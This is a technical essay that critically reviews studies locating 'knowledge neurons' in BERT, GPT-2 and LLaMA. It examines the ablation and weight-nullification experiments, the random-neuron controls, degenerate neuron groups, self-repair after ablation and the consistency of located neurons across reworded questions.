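A neuron with a high score on one wording might only be responding to the grammar or vocabulary of that sentence. So the experimenters picked out the neurons that scored above a set fraction of the highest score for each wording, then kept those picked for a large enough share of the wordings. In the first version, the fraction was 0.3 and the share was half, which left an average of 5.99 neurons per fact. In the final version, they adjusted the share for each relation until the average was between two and five, and ended up with about four.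 Because the small number is partly the experimenters' choice, it isn't evidence that BERT keeps a fact in four neurons.

### Zeroing the activations

In the first version, Dai and colleagues sampled 50 facts from each relation and set the activations of each fact's knowledge neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer fell by 37.03% on average, compared with only 0.39% for an unrelated fact. Doubling the activations raised the probability of the right answer by 46.42% and hardly affected the unrelated fact.

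The final version instead compared the knowledge neurons with neurons chosen for their high activation. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability by 29.03%, while zeroing the high-activation neurons lowered it by 1.47%. Dai and colleagues picked the high-activation neurons with the same filter, again about four per fact. The first version had an off-target control, but neither version had a random-neuron control for this test.

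The high-activation neurons are in one way a stricter comparison than random ones, because a random neuron may be nearly inactive on the prompt, so that zeroing it removes almost nothing. The result shows that a neuron can be very active without mattering much to the answer. But the filter favours neurons that stay active when the wording changes, and many of these also seem to stay active when the fact changes. Two facts from different relations shared an average of 1.92 high-activation neurons, against 0.09 knowledge neurons. The comparison set therefore contained many general-purpose neurons, so it is unsurprising that they had little to do with any particular answer.

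Two facts from the *same* relation shared, on average, 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, so at least some of these neurons must serve the relation or something broader. In one example from the first version, neuron 1122 in layer 10 is a knowledge neuron both for Baku being the capital of Azerbaijan and for the composer Kurt Schwertsik being born in Vienna. Both answers are capital cities, so the neuron may help to produce the names of capitals.

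A 29% drop is also often too small to change the model's answer. Let p be the probability of the right answer and q that of the runner-up. After the drop, the right answer has a probability of 0.71p. Even if the runner-up gained everything the right answer lost, it would have only q + 0.29p, so the right answer stays on top whenever q is below 0.42p. For example, if BERT gives the right answer a probability of 0.50, the ablation lowers it to 0.355, and a runner-up that started at 0.20 can reach 0.345 at most. An average drop of 29% is compatible with BERT losing some facts completely, but it doesn't show that BERT lost any.

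An independent open-source program, *knowledge-neurons*, repeated the zeroing test on a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. The results were similar, but zeroing had a somewhat larger effect on unrelated facts. The program's developer suspected that some of these facts were actually related, because the program had not required them to come from a different relation and could even have picked the same fact twice. The basic effect is therefore probably not an accident of one group's code, but the replication doesn't settle what the effect means.

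### The score is almost the test

The formula for the score has an awkward consequence. Adding up the slope of a function over an interval gives the total change in the function, so

Attr(j) = h̄ⱼ × ∫₀¹ P′(αh̄ⱼ) dα = P(h̄ⱼ) − P(0)

P(h̄ⱼ) is the probability of the right answer in the intact model, and P(0) is the probability after neuron j is zeroed. By the formula as printed, a neuron's score is exactly the drop in probability from zeroing it. Sundararajan and colleagues state the general rule that if the input and the baseline differ in only one variable, that variable's score is the whole difference in output.

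For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 with the neuron intact and 0.45 with the neuron at zero. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.075, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 0.15, which is the fall from 0.60 to 0.45. Dividing this by 0.60 gives the relative drop in probability, 25%, without running the ablation.

An experimenter who follows the formula therefore ranks 36,864 neurons by how much damage zeroing each one does, picks the top few, and then measures how much damage zeroing them does. Zeroing random neurons is bound to do less damage, whether or not BERT stores facts in individual neurons. The same would happen if every fact were spread over thousands of neurons, because some would still matter more than others. The ranking and the test don't match exactly, because the experimenter also filters neurons across wordings and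 zeroes several at once, but these differences don't change the conclusion much.

The size of the drop is still informative, because even the four most damaging neurons could have lowered the probability by only 1%. The off-target result is informative too, because the score doesn't account for other facts, and a neuron that mattered for every answer could have scored just as well. So the 0.39% in the first version is better evidence for the knowledge-neuron idea than showing that random neurons did less damage would have been.

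#### One neuron or a whole layer

Dai and colleagues probably didn't change one neuron at a time, although their formula does and the argument assumes they did. They report that finding the neurons for a fact with nine wordings took 13.3 seconds on average. Changing each neuron separately, in 20 steps, would have required 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million, gradient calculations. That is about half a million per second, far too many for a single graphics card of the time. If they instead scaled all the activations in a layer together from zero to their actual values, one gradient calculation would have served all 3,072 neurons. They would then have needed only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 calculations, or about 160 per second, which is quite plausible.

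*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) had already described a shortcut of this kind, called "neuron integrated gradients". The experimenter moves the network's input gradually from a baseline to its actual value, which changes all of a layer's neurons along the way. Each neuron's score is the sum, over all the steps, of its slope times its change in activation.

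When the method raises all the neurons in a layer from zero together, their scores add up to the damage from zeroing the whole layer, and a neuron's score no longer measures the damage from zeroing it alone. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, the output is 1. Raising both from zero together gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is always the smaller. Yet zeroing x₂ does as much damage as zeroing x₁, since either change takes the output to 0.

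The error can also go the other way. The function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and still outputs 1 if only one of them is zeroed, because each is a backup for the other. Scaling both inputs up together from 0 gives each a score of ½. Joint scaling is arguably better here, because it finds the two backups that one-at-a-time zeroing would miss.

So in practice, Dai and colleagues probably selected neurons using a measure closely related to the outcome they tested, which makes the test slightly less circular. The comparison with random neurons is still just as weak, because nearly any reasonable measure of a neuron's influence on the answer would pick neurons whose ablation does more damage than ablating four random ones out of 36,864.

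#### What held-out prompts would add

One partial remedy is to choose the neurons using some wordings and test them on others. A neuron that scored well only because of a quirk in one sentence would then lose its advantage. PARAREL averages eight or nine wordings per relation, which is enough for such a split, and later researchers tested knowledge neurons on reworded queries.

Dai and colleagues call it "somewhat unfair" to compare activations on the same prompts they had used to find the neurons, so they collected new sentences from the Bing search engine. In the paper's first version, knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.451 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object of the fact, with the object blanked out. The average was 0.020 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. They only recorded activations on these sentences and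 did not repeat the zeroing test.

The comparison of activations is also weaker evidence than it looks. It used activations measured at the blank, and in the subject-only sentences the blank stood for some other word. A neuron that helps BERT predict "Baku" in any sentence would be active when the missing word is "Baku" and inactive when it isn't, even if it stored nothing about Azerbaijan.

Testing on held-out wordings doesn't solve this problem either, because a neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" everywhere will also raise it for every rewording of the question about Ireland's capital. The experimenter needs to test a different fact with the same answer, such as "James Joyce was born in __". If zeroing the neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" there as well, the neuron is not specific to the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.

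### Erasing a relation

In the second test, Dai and colleagues tried to remove all of BERT's knowledge of a relation, such as where people were born. They found the knowledge neurons for every fact in the relation and kept those that recurred across many facts. In the first version, this gave 6 to 27 neurons, and they replaced each neuron's outgoing weights with the embedding of BERT's unknown-word token (the vector that represents it). In the final version, they took 20 neurons and set their outgoing weights to zero.

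This amounts to zeroing the neurons' activations at every position, whereas the zeroing test zeroed activations only at the blank. The edit therefore covers more positions, and it also involves more neurons.

The final version measures the result in perplexity, where higher is worse. The table also gives the accuracies from the first version to help interpret the perplexities.

| Relation | Accuracy, first version | Perplexity on this relation, final version | Perplexity on other relations, final version |
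|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2.62% → 1.08% | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 43.33% → 26.44% | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 1.09% → 0.55% | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 32.40% → 12.80% | 58.0 → 140.0 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

In all four cases the edit harmed its own relation much more than the others. This off-target result is fairly striking, since the 20 neurons make up only about 0.05% of the total.

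"Erasing" is still too strong a word, because BERT predicted the right country of citizenship 26% of the time even after the edit in the first version. For two of the four relations, there was little to erase. Before the edit, BERT got only 2.62% of birthplaces and 1.09% of occupations right, so the "knowledge neurons" for these relations came almost entirely from facts it got wrong. If perplexity covers only the missing word, it is the inverse of the typical probability of the right answer. A perplexity of 1,450 would then mean a probability of about 0.07%, which the edit lowered to about 0.03%.

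This test had no control neurons. Clearing the outgoing weights of 20 random neurons would probably have done little, for the reasons above. A more useful control would have been to clear 20 neurons belonging to another relation and measure the damage to this one. The figures for other relations instead measure the damage from clearing this relation's neurons. They are also averages, so they could hide serious damage to a closely related relation. For example, removing the work-location neurons raised perplexity on other relations by 10%, but the average doesn't show whether most of that increase came from relations whose answers are also places.

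### Replacing one answer with another

The third test tries to change a fact. If t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one, the basic edit to each knowledge neuron's outgoing weights is

vⱼ → vⱼ − t + t′

The neuron then adds hⱼ(t′ − t) to the residual stream, on top of what it added before. BERT scores candidate answers with the same embeddings, so this should make it less likely to give the old answer and more likely to give the new one.

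In the first version, Dai and colleagues gave only three examples of edits, each of which replaced a wrong answer with the right one. BERT originally completed "Steve Jobs works for" with "Microsoft", but answered "Apple" after a change to four neurons. The other two edits changed its answer for the official language of Haiti from English to French, and its answer for the language in which the program CherryPy was written from English to Python.

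The final version has a proper test, in which the new answers were false but of the same type as the correct ones. Editing the knowledge neurons made BERT give the new answer 34.4% of the time, while the same edit to an equal number of random neurons never did. Only this test, of the three, had a random-neuron control.

### Paul Christiano's criticism

A month after the paper's first version appeared, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano criticised it in an online forum. He was replying to a post that had called it perhaps the most exciting machine learning paper of the year so far. Most of his objections still apply to the final version, though some do not.

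Christiano pointed out that zeroing the neurons reduced the right answer's probability by only about 40%, so BERT evidently retained a good deal of information about the fact. Even a complete loss would not have shown that the neurons stored the fact, because a working network can be fragile. The post's author agreed with many of the criticisms but replied that finding the first 40% of where a fact is stored would be progress. He or she did not insist that Dai and colleagues had done so.

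This reply wrongly treats the probability drop as a share of the stored knowledge. Suppose that zeroing some neurons always halves the odds of the right answer. If the answer had a probability of 0.60, its odds fall from 1.5 to 1 to 0.75 to 1, and its probability falls to 0.43, a drop of 29%. The same halving lowers a probability of 0.95 by 5% and a probability of 0.05 by 49%. The neurons contribute equally to the odds in all three cases, so the percentage drop depends mostly on how confident BERT was before the ablation.

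Another objection concerned the unrelated facts. Dai and colleagues considered a drop of 0.39% negligible, but Christiano thought it rather large for removing about 0.02% of the MLP neurons. Developers often train networks with dropout, which sets a random tenth of certain values to zero at each training step so that the network learns to work without them. Extrapolating from 0.02% of the neurons to 10%, Christiano estimated that the probability would fall fiftyfold, whereas a network trained with dropout should still work. Christiano concluded that knowledge neurons may well have functions unrelated to their own fact.

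The arithmetic is not quite right. Going from 0.02% to 10% takes 500 steps, and losing 0.4% at each step leaves 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the original probability, which is a sevenfold fall. With the unrounded figures (5.99 neurons and 0.39%), the fall is about elevenfold. For a fiftyfold fall, each step would have to remove nearly 0.8%. The argument is also wrong about how BERT's dropout works. Dropout zeroes a tenth of the numbers in each MLP layer's output, not a tenth of the layer's neurons, so BERT was never trained with these neurons zeroed.

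A sevenfold loss would still be substantial, and the post's author also found the effect on unrelated facts surprisingly large. But extrapolation is a poor way to settle whether 0.39% is larger than the effect of removing any six neurons. Zeroing six random neurons and measuring the effect on the same unrelated facts would test this directly. Neither version of the paper includes that comparison.

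Christiano also found it odd that Dai and colleagues erased relations by writing in the embedding for unknown words, since this adds something new to the stream and might disrupt the whole model. The final version uses zeros instead, which removes the objection. The effect of this change is hard to isolate because the number of neurons changed as well. For place of birth, overwriting 6 neurons with the unknown-word embedding raised perplexity on other relations by 6.9%, while zeroing 20 neurons raised it by only 1.1%, which fits Christiano's suspicion. For citizenship, however, overwriting 18 neurons raised it by 1.9%, and zeroing 20 raised it by 4.1%.

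Christiano suspected that the attribution method hardly mattered for choosing neurons. He thought that searching directly for neurons whose removal damages the answer would probably work even better, and that the attribution score might just be a noisy version of that search. The formula shows that he was close to right.

In the replies, the post's author was surprised that Dai and colleagues had used single neurons rather than combinations, and took the method's success despite this as further evidence that the effect was real. Another commenter pointed to evidence that many neurons in BERT seem to represent one concept on one dataset and a completely different one on another. Knowledge neurons could be exceptions, or PARAREL's short, uniform sentences could make them look more specialised than they are.

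The final version only partly addresses Christiano's two objections to the updating test. The first was that three examples proved little, and the second was that adding t′ − t to the outgoing weights of *any* active neuron should push the model from the old answer towards the new one. The larger trial addresses the first objection. But random neurons are a weak test of the second, because many of them are barely active at the blank, and if hⱼ is close to zero, then so is hⱼ(t′ − t), whatever the neuron stores. The right comparison is with neurons about as active on the prompt as the knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues already had a set of highly active neurons, but they used it only in the zeroing test, which had no random set.

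## Degenerate knowledge neurons: both operations tried against random neurons

The BERT experiments looked for one small set of neurons per fact. But a model may have several such sets for one fact, any of which is enough, so ablating only one set would not reveal its role. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has looked for such sets since 2023. In 2024 it also tried both activation zeroing and weight nullification, with random neurons as a control.

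### Several groups for one fact

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) takes the word "degeneracy" from biology, where it describes different structures that can perform the same function but also have functions of their own. Deleting a degenerate group of neurons leaves one fact intact but may damage others, whereas deleting a merely redundant copy does no damage.

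Chen and colleagues give the example of a fact with ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 makes little difference, but suppressing all five makes the right answer much less likely. They infer that both groups store the fact and that the model needs at least one of them.

Their algorithm counts a set of neurons as degenerate if suppressing only part of the set lowers the answer's probability by no more than a threshold T_low, and suppressing all of it lowers the probability by more than a threshold T_high. Each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets to check, so they looked only for pairs. They found pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and also in the monolingual BERT and GPT-2, so the duplicates were not simply one copy per language.

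T_high must be at least twice T_low for these conditions to show that two neurons back each other up. Suppose T_low is 5 percentage points and T_high is 7. If ablating either neuron alone causes a 4-point drop and ablating both causes an 8-point drop, the pair would qualify as degenerate even though the two effects simply add up.

The pairs also did badly in a later test, where suppressing them had little effect on the facts they supposedly stored. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, found that suppressing one neuron of a pair in GPT-2 raised the answer's probability by 0.8% on average, and suppressing both lowered it by 0.9%.

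### Grouping neurons by connection strength

The final version, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), defines groups of any size. The method starts from a fact's knowledge neurons, which an adapted form of integrated gradients picks out, and sorts them into clusters. It assumes that tightly connected neurons store knowledge together. For two neurons in adjacent layers, the distance is

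d = 1/|w|

where w is the weight that connects them. For neurons further apart, the distance is the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. Neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart.

The algorithm then raises a distance threshold R from zero and puts two neurons in the same cluster once R exceeds the distance between them. Suppose neuron b has a weight of 0.5 to neuron a, 0.25 to c and 0.05 to d, so the distances are 2, 4 and 20. The cluster {a, b} forms at R = 2 and lasts until c joins at R = 4, a range of 2. The cluster {a, b, c} lasts until d joins at R = 20, a range of 16. The algorithm keeps clusters whose range is more than half the widest, so here it keeps {a, b, c} and drops {a, b}. Finally, it discards any cluster for which the right answer's probability is below 0.3 when that cluster is active.

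Neurons in different layers have no direct connection weight, because they influence each other only through the residual stream. Chen and colleagues do not say which stored numbers they used for w. They list other simplifications in an appendix. The distance ignores the sign of the weight, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it. The method also leaves out every neuron that isn't a knowledge neuron, although much of the influence between two knowledge neurons could pass through the omitted neurons.

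### Suppressing some groups, then all of them

Chen and colleagues tested the groups on GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA2-7b (2023), using facts tied to a date, such as which team an athlete played for in a given year. They suppressed a fact's groups one after another and recorded the probability drop. If each group is enough for the fact on its own, the drop should stay small until the last group is suppressed. They report drops under about 20% while at least one group remained, and about 40% to 60% once all were suppressed.

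The preprint gives the averages behind this pattern. The table compares the new method with K-Means, a standard clustering algorithm.

| Model and number of groups | New method: some → all suppressed | K-Means: some → all suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2 groups | 7.9% → 53% | 27.4% → 38.3% |
| GPT-2, 4 groups | 12% → 92% | 27.8% → 44.6% |
| GPT-2, 6 groups | 3.1% → 32% | 28.9% → 30.5% |
| LLaMA2, 2 groups | 2.8% → 15.6% | 2.8% → 16.1% |
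| LLaMA2, 5 groups | 8.4% → 49.9% | 25.8% → 41.4% |

In GPT-2, the jump at the end is large, and it doesn't appear with K-Means groups. In LLaMA2 with two groups, the methods give indistinguishable results. Suppressing every group there causes a drop of only about 16%, so the model evidently had other ways to reach the answer.

The final version replaces these pairs of numbers with a single score for how sudden the last change is:

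score = |drop with all suppressed − mean drop with some suppressed| / standard deviation of the drops with some suppressed

If the total drop grows evenly as four groups are removed one by one, from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%, the score is 2.4. Even growth with other numbers of groups gives scores between about 2 and 3. In GPT-2, when a fact has four or more groups, K-Means and another standard algorithm, DBSCAN, mostly score between 1 and 6. The new method scores between 10 and 19, so the drop does not grow evenly when its groups are removed.

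With only two groups there is one partial drop and no standard deviation, so Chen and colleagues use the difference in percentage points instead. For GPT-2 this is 53 − 7.9 = 45.1. They average this difference with the ratios for larger sets, although writing the drops as fractions would shrink it to 0.451 and leave the ratios unchanged. Without the two-group column, the new method's average for GPT-2 falls from 26.8 to 23.2, and its best competitor's rises from 8.7 to 10.5. The new method's average is then a little over twice its competitor's, down from about three times.

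The score also doesn't account for the direction of the change. In the preprint, partly suppressing one competing method's three-group sets in GPT-2 caused a 15.5% drop, while fully suppressing them caused a drop of only 7.3%. This pattern is the opposite of degeneracy, but it can still produce a high score.

#### No random neurons in this test

The competing methods were all other ways of grouping knowledge neurons. Chen and colleagues did not suppress random neurons here, so the test cannot show how much of the damage would come from suppressing any equal number of neurons. A more useful control would have split the same knowledge neurons into random groups of the same sizes. If random groups produced the same jump, the connection weights would not explain it.

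The comparison is also somewhat unequal. The new method keeps only groups that can hold the answer's probability at 0.3 or above, and the test then checks whether the probability stays high while one group remains. The general-purpose clustering algorithms use only the distances. Part of the new method's advantage may therefore come from selecting groups by a criterion close to the tested outcome, much like the attribution score in BERT.

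A sudden jump can occur even when the groups are not each enough for the fact. Suppose a model gives the right answer odds of 49 to 1, a probability of 0.98, and removing either of two groups divides the odds by 7. After one removal the odds are 7 to 1 and the probability is 0.875, a drop of 11%. After both, the odds are even and the drop is 49%. This looks like degeneracy, but the two groups contribute equally and neither compensates for the loss of the other. This explanation requires a very confident model, and it works less well with many groups. If six groups shared the same total effect, removing five would already lower the probability by 33%, more than Chen and colleagues report.

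"Enough for the fact" also has a limited meaning here. The experimenters suppressed only the fact's other groups, so no group produced the answer without the rest of the network.

#### Rises in probability, and impossible drops

Some suppressions raised the probability of the right answer. This happened on average with the pairs from 2023 and with a few large sets from the other clustering methods. Chen and colleagues suggested in the preprint that the remaining neurons compensate and do better than before. Some of the suppressed neurons may also have been lowering the right answer's probability, or the rises, most of them around 1%, may not be meaningful.

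The preprint lists average "drops" of 110% to 126%, including 125.5% for the new method on LLaMA2 with twelve groups. A drop can't exceed 100% under the stated formula, because a probability can't fall below zero. The researchers also excluded facts whose drop exceeded 900, because they judged that the model hadn't known them. No fall can be that large either, so the filter presumably caught steep rises from tiny starting probabilities. Excluding facts by their starting probability would have been safer, because a filter on the outcome may remove cases that count against the hypothesis.

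### Zeroed values and nullified weights

Chen and colleagues used both operations in a different experiment, on robustness to errors in the question. They first fine-tuned the models on the facts to make sure the models knew them. They then damaged each query by replacing, adding or deleting a token. They suppressed neurons by zeroing either their values or their connection weights. They did this to the degenerate knowledge neurons, to the fact's other knowledge neurons, and to an equal number of random neurons, and they also ran the models with nothing suppressed.

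For each fact they recorded how much lower the answer's probability was on the damaged query than on the clean one:

fragility = (probability on clean query − probability on damaged query) / probability on clean query

Fragility was low when nothing was suppressed. Suppressing the degenerate neurons raised it to about 30–50%, higher than any of the alternatives did. Both operations gave this result in both models.

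The significance tests show the margins more clearly. The table shows Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread across facts.

| Degenerate neurons compared with | GPT-2, values | GPT-2, weights | LLaMA2, values | LLaMA2, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other knowledge neurons | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Random neurons | 1.92 | 2.07 | 2.14 | 2.15 |

The differences from random neurons are very large. But the random neurons matched the degenerate neurons only in number, while an attribution method had already picked the degenerate neurons for their influence on the answer. The other knowledge neurons passed the same selection, so they are the better comparison. Against them, the difference is only about a quarter as large in three of the four cases. That difference may be slightly understated, because when a fact had too few other knowledge neurons,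 the researchers filled out the set with randomly chosen degenerate ones.

All the p-values are below 0.00001, but this is not very informative with so many facts. The test statistics imply about 3,350 facts per comparison, which matches the number of queries in the dataset for 2018. The tests therefore measure how consistent the difference is across facts, not how much it would change with another draw of random neurons.

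#### Which weights did they nullify?

Chen and colleagues never say whether nullifying weights meant clearing a neuron's incoming weights, its outgoing weights, both, or only some of the entries. The final paper uses "connection weight" for w, the supposed weight between two neurons, and the preprint introduces weight editing right after the matrix of distances between neurons. This suggests that they altered links between particular neurons. Elsewhere, they measure how much fine-tuning changes a neuron using its "feed-forward" and "projection" weights, which in GPT-2 are its incoming and outgoing weights. The appendix on simplifications deals with the distance measure and does not settle the question.

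If the researchers had zeroed activations at every token position and zeroed each neuron's outgoing weights, the two operations would have produced identical outputs, and the effect sizes would differ only if the comparison neurons did. The results against other knowledge neurons are nearly the same in GPT-2, at 0.47 and 0.46, but in LLaMA2 one is twice the other.

Leftover biases can't explain the mismatch, because it is in LLaMA2, which, unlike GPT-2, has no biases. Perhaps the researchers zeroed activations at only one token position, while the weight edit affected every position. They may also have zeroed only some of each neuron's weights, or drawn new random neurons for each operation, though a new draw seems unlikely to double the effect.

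They also doubled the neurons' values or weights on damaged queries that the models had got wrong. Doubling the degenerate neurons corrected about twice as many answers as doubling other knowledge neurons. The test statistics imply about 560 such queries for GPT-2 but only 87 for LLaMA2, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is small.

Doubling could have shown which weights the researchers changed. Doubling a neuron's outgoing weights has the same effect as doubling its activation, but doubling all three sets of weights in LLaMA2 multiplies the neuron's contribution by about eight when its gate is wide open. In GPT-2, the effect size against other knowledge neurons was 1.31 for values and 0.54 for weights, so here too the two operations were probably not equivalent.

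The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that both ways of suppressing these neurons made the models more sensitive to errors in the question. It is weak evidence about whether activation zeroing and weight nullification agree in general. When both remove the whole neuron, algebra is enough to settle that question.

### Fragility is not lost knowledge

The fragility measure compares the same damaged model's answers to a clean query and a misspelled one, so it can miss a loss that affects both. Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 on the clean query and 0.72 on the misspelled one.

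| What the ablation does | Clean query | Misspelled query | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Halves both probabilities | 0.40 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Halves only the misspelled one | 0.80 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Lowers both to the same level | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0% |

An ablation that halves both probabilities does serious damage but doesn't change the measure. An ablation that leaves the probability on the clean query unchanged gets the highest score. In the last row, the model's confidence in the fact has fallen by more than half, yet the model appears perfectly robust. Fragility could therefore rise from 10% to 40% with a large loss of the fact, a small loss or none.

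Chen and colleagues present this as a test of robustness, and the measure is reasonable for that purpose. The same numbers are not enough to establish that the suppressed neurons store the facts. That would also require measuring how much suppression lowers the probability on the clean query.

A supplementary test comes closer. It counts how many damaged queries the intact models answered correctly but got wrong after suppression. Suppressing degenerate neurons again reduced accuracy more than suppressing the other sets. But the plotted drops are at most about ten percentage points, so the models still answered the great majority of these queries correctly.

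The fine-tuning is a further complication, because the researchers had just trained the models on these facts in fixed wording, with 50 passes through the training data according to their listed settings. Knowledge learned this way may depend more on the exact wording than knowledge learned from ordinary text, and may be in different neurons.

### When ablating one group changes nothing

Redundancy is a problem for ablation regardless of these experiments' weaknesses. An experimenter who ablates two redundant groups of neurons separately will find that neither seems to matter, because whether a group is necessary depends on what else is still working.

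Testing combinations of neurons would address this, but there are too many to test them all. BERT-base has about 679 million pairs of MLP neurons, and a group may contain far more than two. Chen and colleagues reduce the number by searching only among knowledge neurons, but this may miss a backup that is inactive until something else fails.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that this can happen by constructing a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation and the same slope, and removing either one alone has no effect. No score based only on this information from the intact model can distinguish the two. The difference appears only after the experimenter removes the part that the backup stands in for.

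Their main example is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the right name. The model's score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57, and removing all three heads lowers this margin only to 2.29. Eight other heads compensate, roughly tripling their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the eight others together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

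To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths that did about as much damage as the main heads. When they removed these sets instead, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The same approach should work for groups of MLP neurons, but this experiment used only attention heads.

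### Later layers can compensate

Two groups of neurons can be redundant even if neither changes when the other is ablated, as in the example with odds of 49 to 1. With the backup heads, by contrast, later parts of the model change what they do after the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Activation zeroing and weight nullification trigger self-repair equally when both remove the whole neuron.

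McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The total effect is how much the logit changes once the replacement has affected every later layer.

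In most layers, the total effect of removal was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though removing a layer could also disrupt those that depend on it. For attention layers near the middle of the model, downstream changes restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 2.0 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6, so an experimenter would badly underestimate the layer's contribution.

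McGrath and colleagues traced the recovery to two changes. A later attention layer added more to the answer than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally suppress the leading answer, suppressed it less. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the reason models learn to compensate. These experiments ablated whole layers, and the proportions could be quite different for a few neurons.

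More recent work disputes whether anything is being repaired. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent compensation is the release of a brake that was already on. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal that separated "true" from "false". Instead of just deleting this signal, they turned it down gradually, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its full opposite (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later units, many of them neurons, contributed to the right verdict. Most followed a straight line:

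contribution = a + γλ

For 52 of the units, γ was negative. If a = 0 and γ = −1, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model, working against the right verdict, and 0 once the signal is gone. The unit follows the same rule throughout, but an experimenter who compares only these two points sees an improvement of 1 and may think a backup has switched on.

A standby would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at three strengths and predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. This result favours the brake over the standby, at least for this task. They chose units whose outgoing weights favour or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the proportion of brakes may differ among other units.

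Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, an open model. As the removals accumulated, the net contribution of backup heads grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, until the suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth removal.

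A third possible cause is the arithmetic of rescaling. Models rescale the residual stream before using it, so if an ablation shortens the stream vector from 10 to 8, everything that remains counts for 25% more. Ahmad and colleagues found that this effect explained at most 4.5% of the changes they examined. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, the backup heads still grew about 80% as much.

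What a small drop after ablation shows about storage depends on its cause. If a second group of neurons takes over, the model may hold the fact in two places. If a component that was suppressing the answer now suppresses it less, that component appears to help but may carry no information about the fact, and the answer survives because other parts of the model already supported it. A small drop is therefore poor evidence that the ablated neurons don't store the fact, and equally poor evidence that a second copy exists elsewhere.

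## Rewording the question, and testing grammar instead of facts

The experiments so far mostly varied which neurons to switch off. Two studies from 2024 kept the ablation but varied the question, one by rewording it and the other by testing grammar, where there is no fact to look up. If a few neurons hold a fact, switching them off should remove it however the question is worded. If the locating method really finds stored facts, it should presumably have less success with a grammatical choice such as "that horses" or "those horses".

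### How often do rewordings share neurons?

The group that had studied degenerate neurons ran the rewording study. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, took 27,610 facts from PARAREL and located knowledge neurons separately for each wording of each fact. They then gave every fact a consistency score:

score = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

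Suppose three questions about Ireland's capital lead to the neurons {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. Two of the six different neurons (a and b) appear more than once, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter version would count only neuron a, which appears in all three sets. Chen and colleagues chose the looser version so that an occasional error in locating neurons would matter less.

They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1, and repeated the analysis with three locating methods.

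| Model | Inconsistent facts, by method | Inconsistent by all three methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60–61% | 55% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 82–85% | 77% |

For 77% of the facts in LLaMA3-8b, no method found a stable set of neurons. Even the facts that counted as consistent had an average score of only 0.16 to 0.19, which means that more than four in five of their neurons appeared for only one wording.

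The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are versions of integrated gradients and may share its faults. Chen and colleagues also report a t-test showing that consistent and inconsistent facts have very different scores. But they had sorted the facts by that score, so the test was almost certain to show a difference.

The score also has no baseline. If the ten neurons for each of nine wordings were random picks from LLaMA3-8b's 458,752, the expected score would be about 0.0001, or 0.003 if all the neurons came from one layer. The inconsistent facts averaged 0.03, so their wordings share more neurons than expected by chance. But some neurons may recur for every question, whatever the fact. To find out, the experimenter would have to compute the same score for wordings of different facts.

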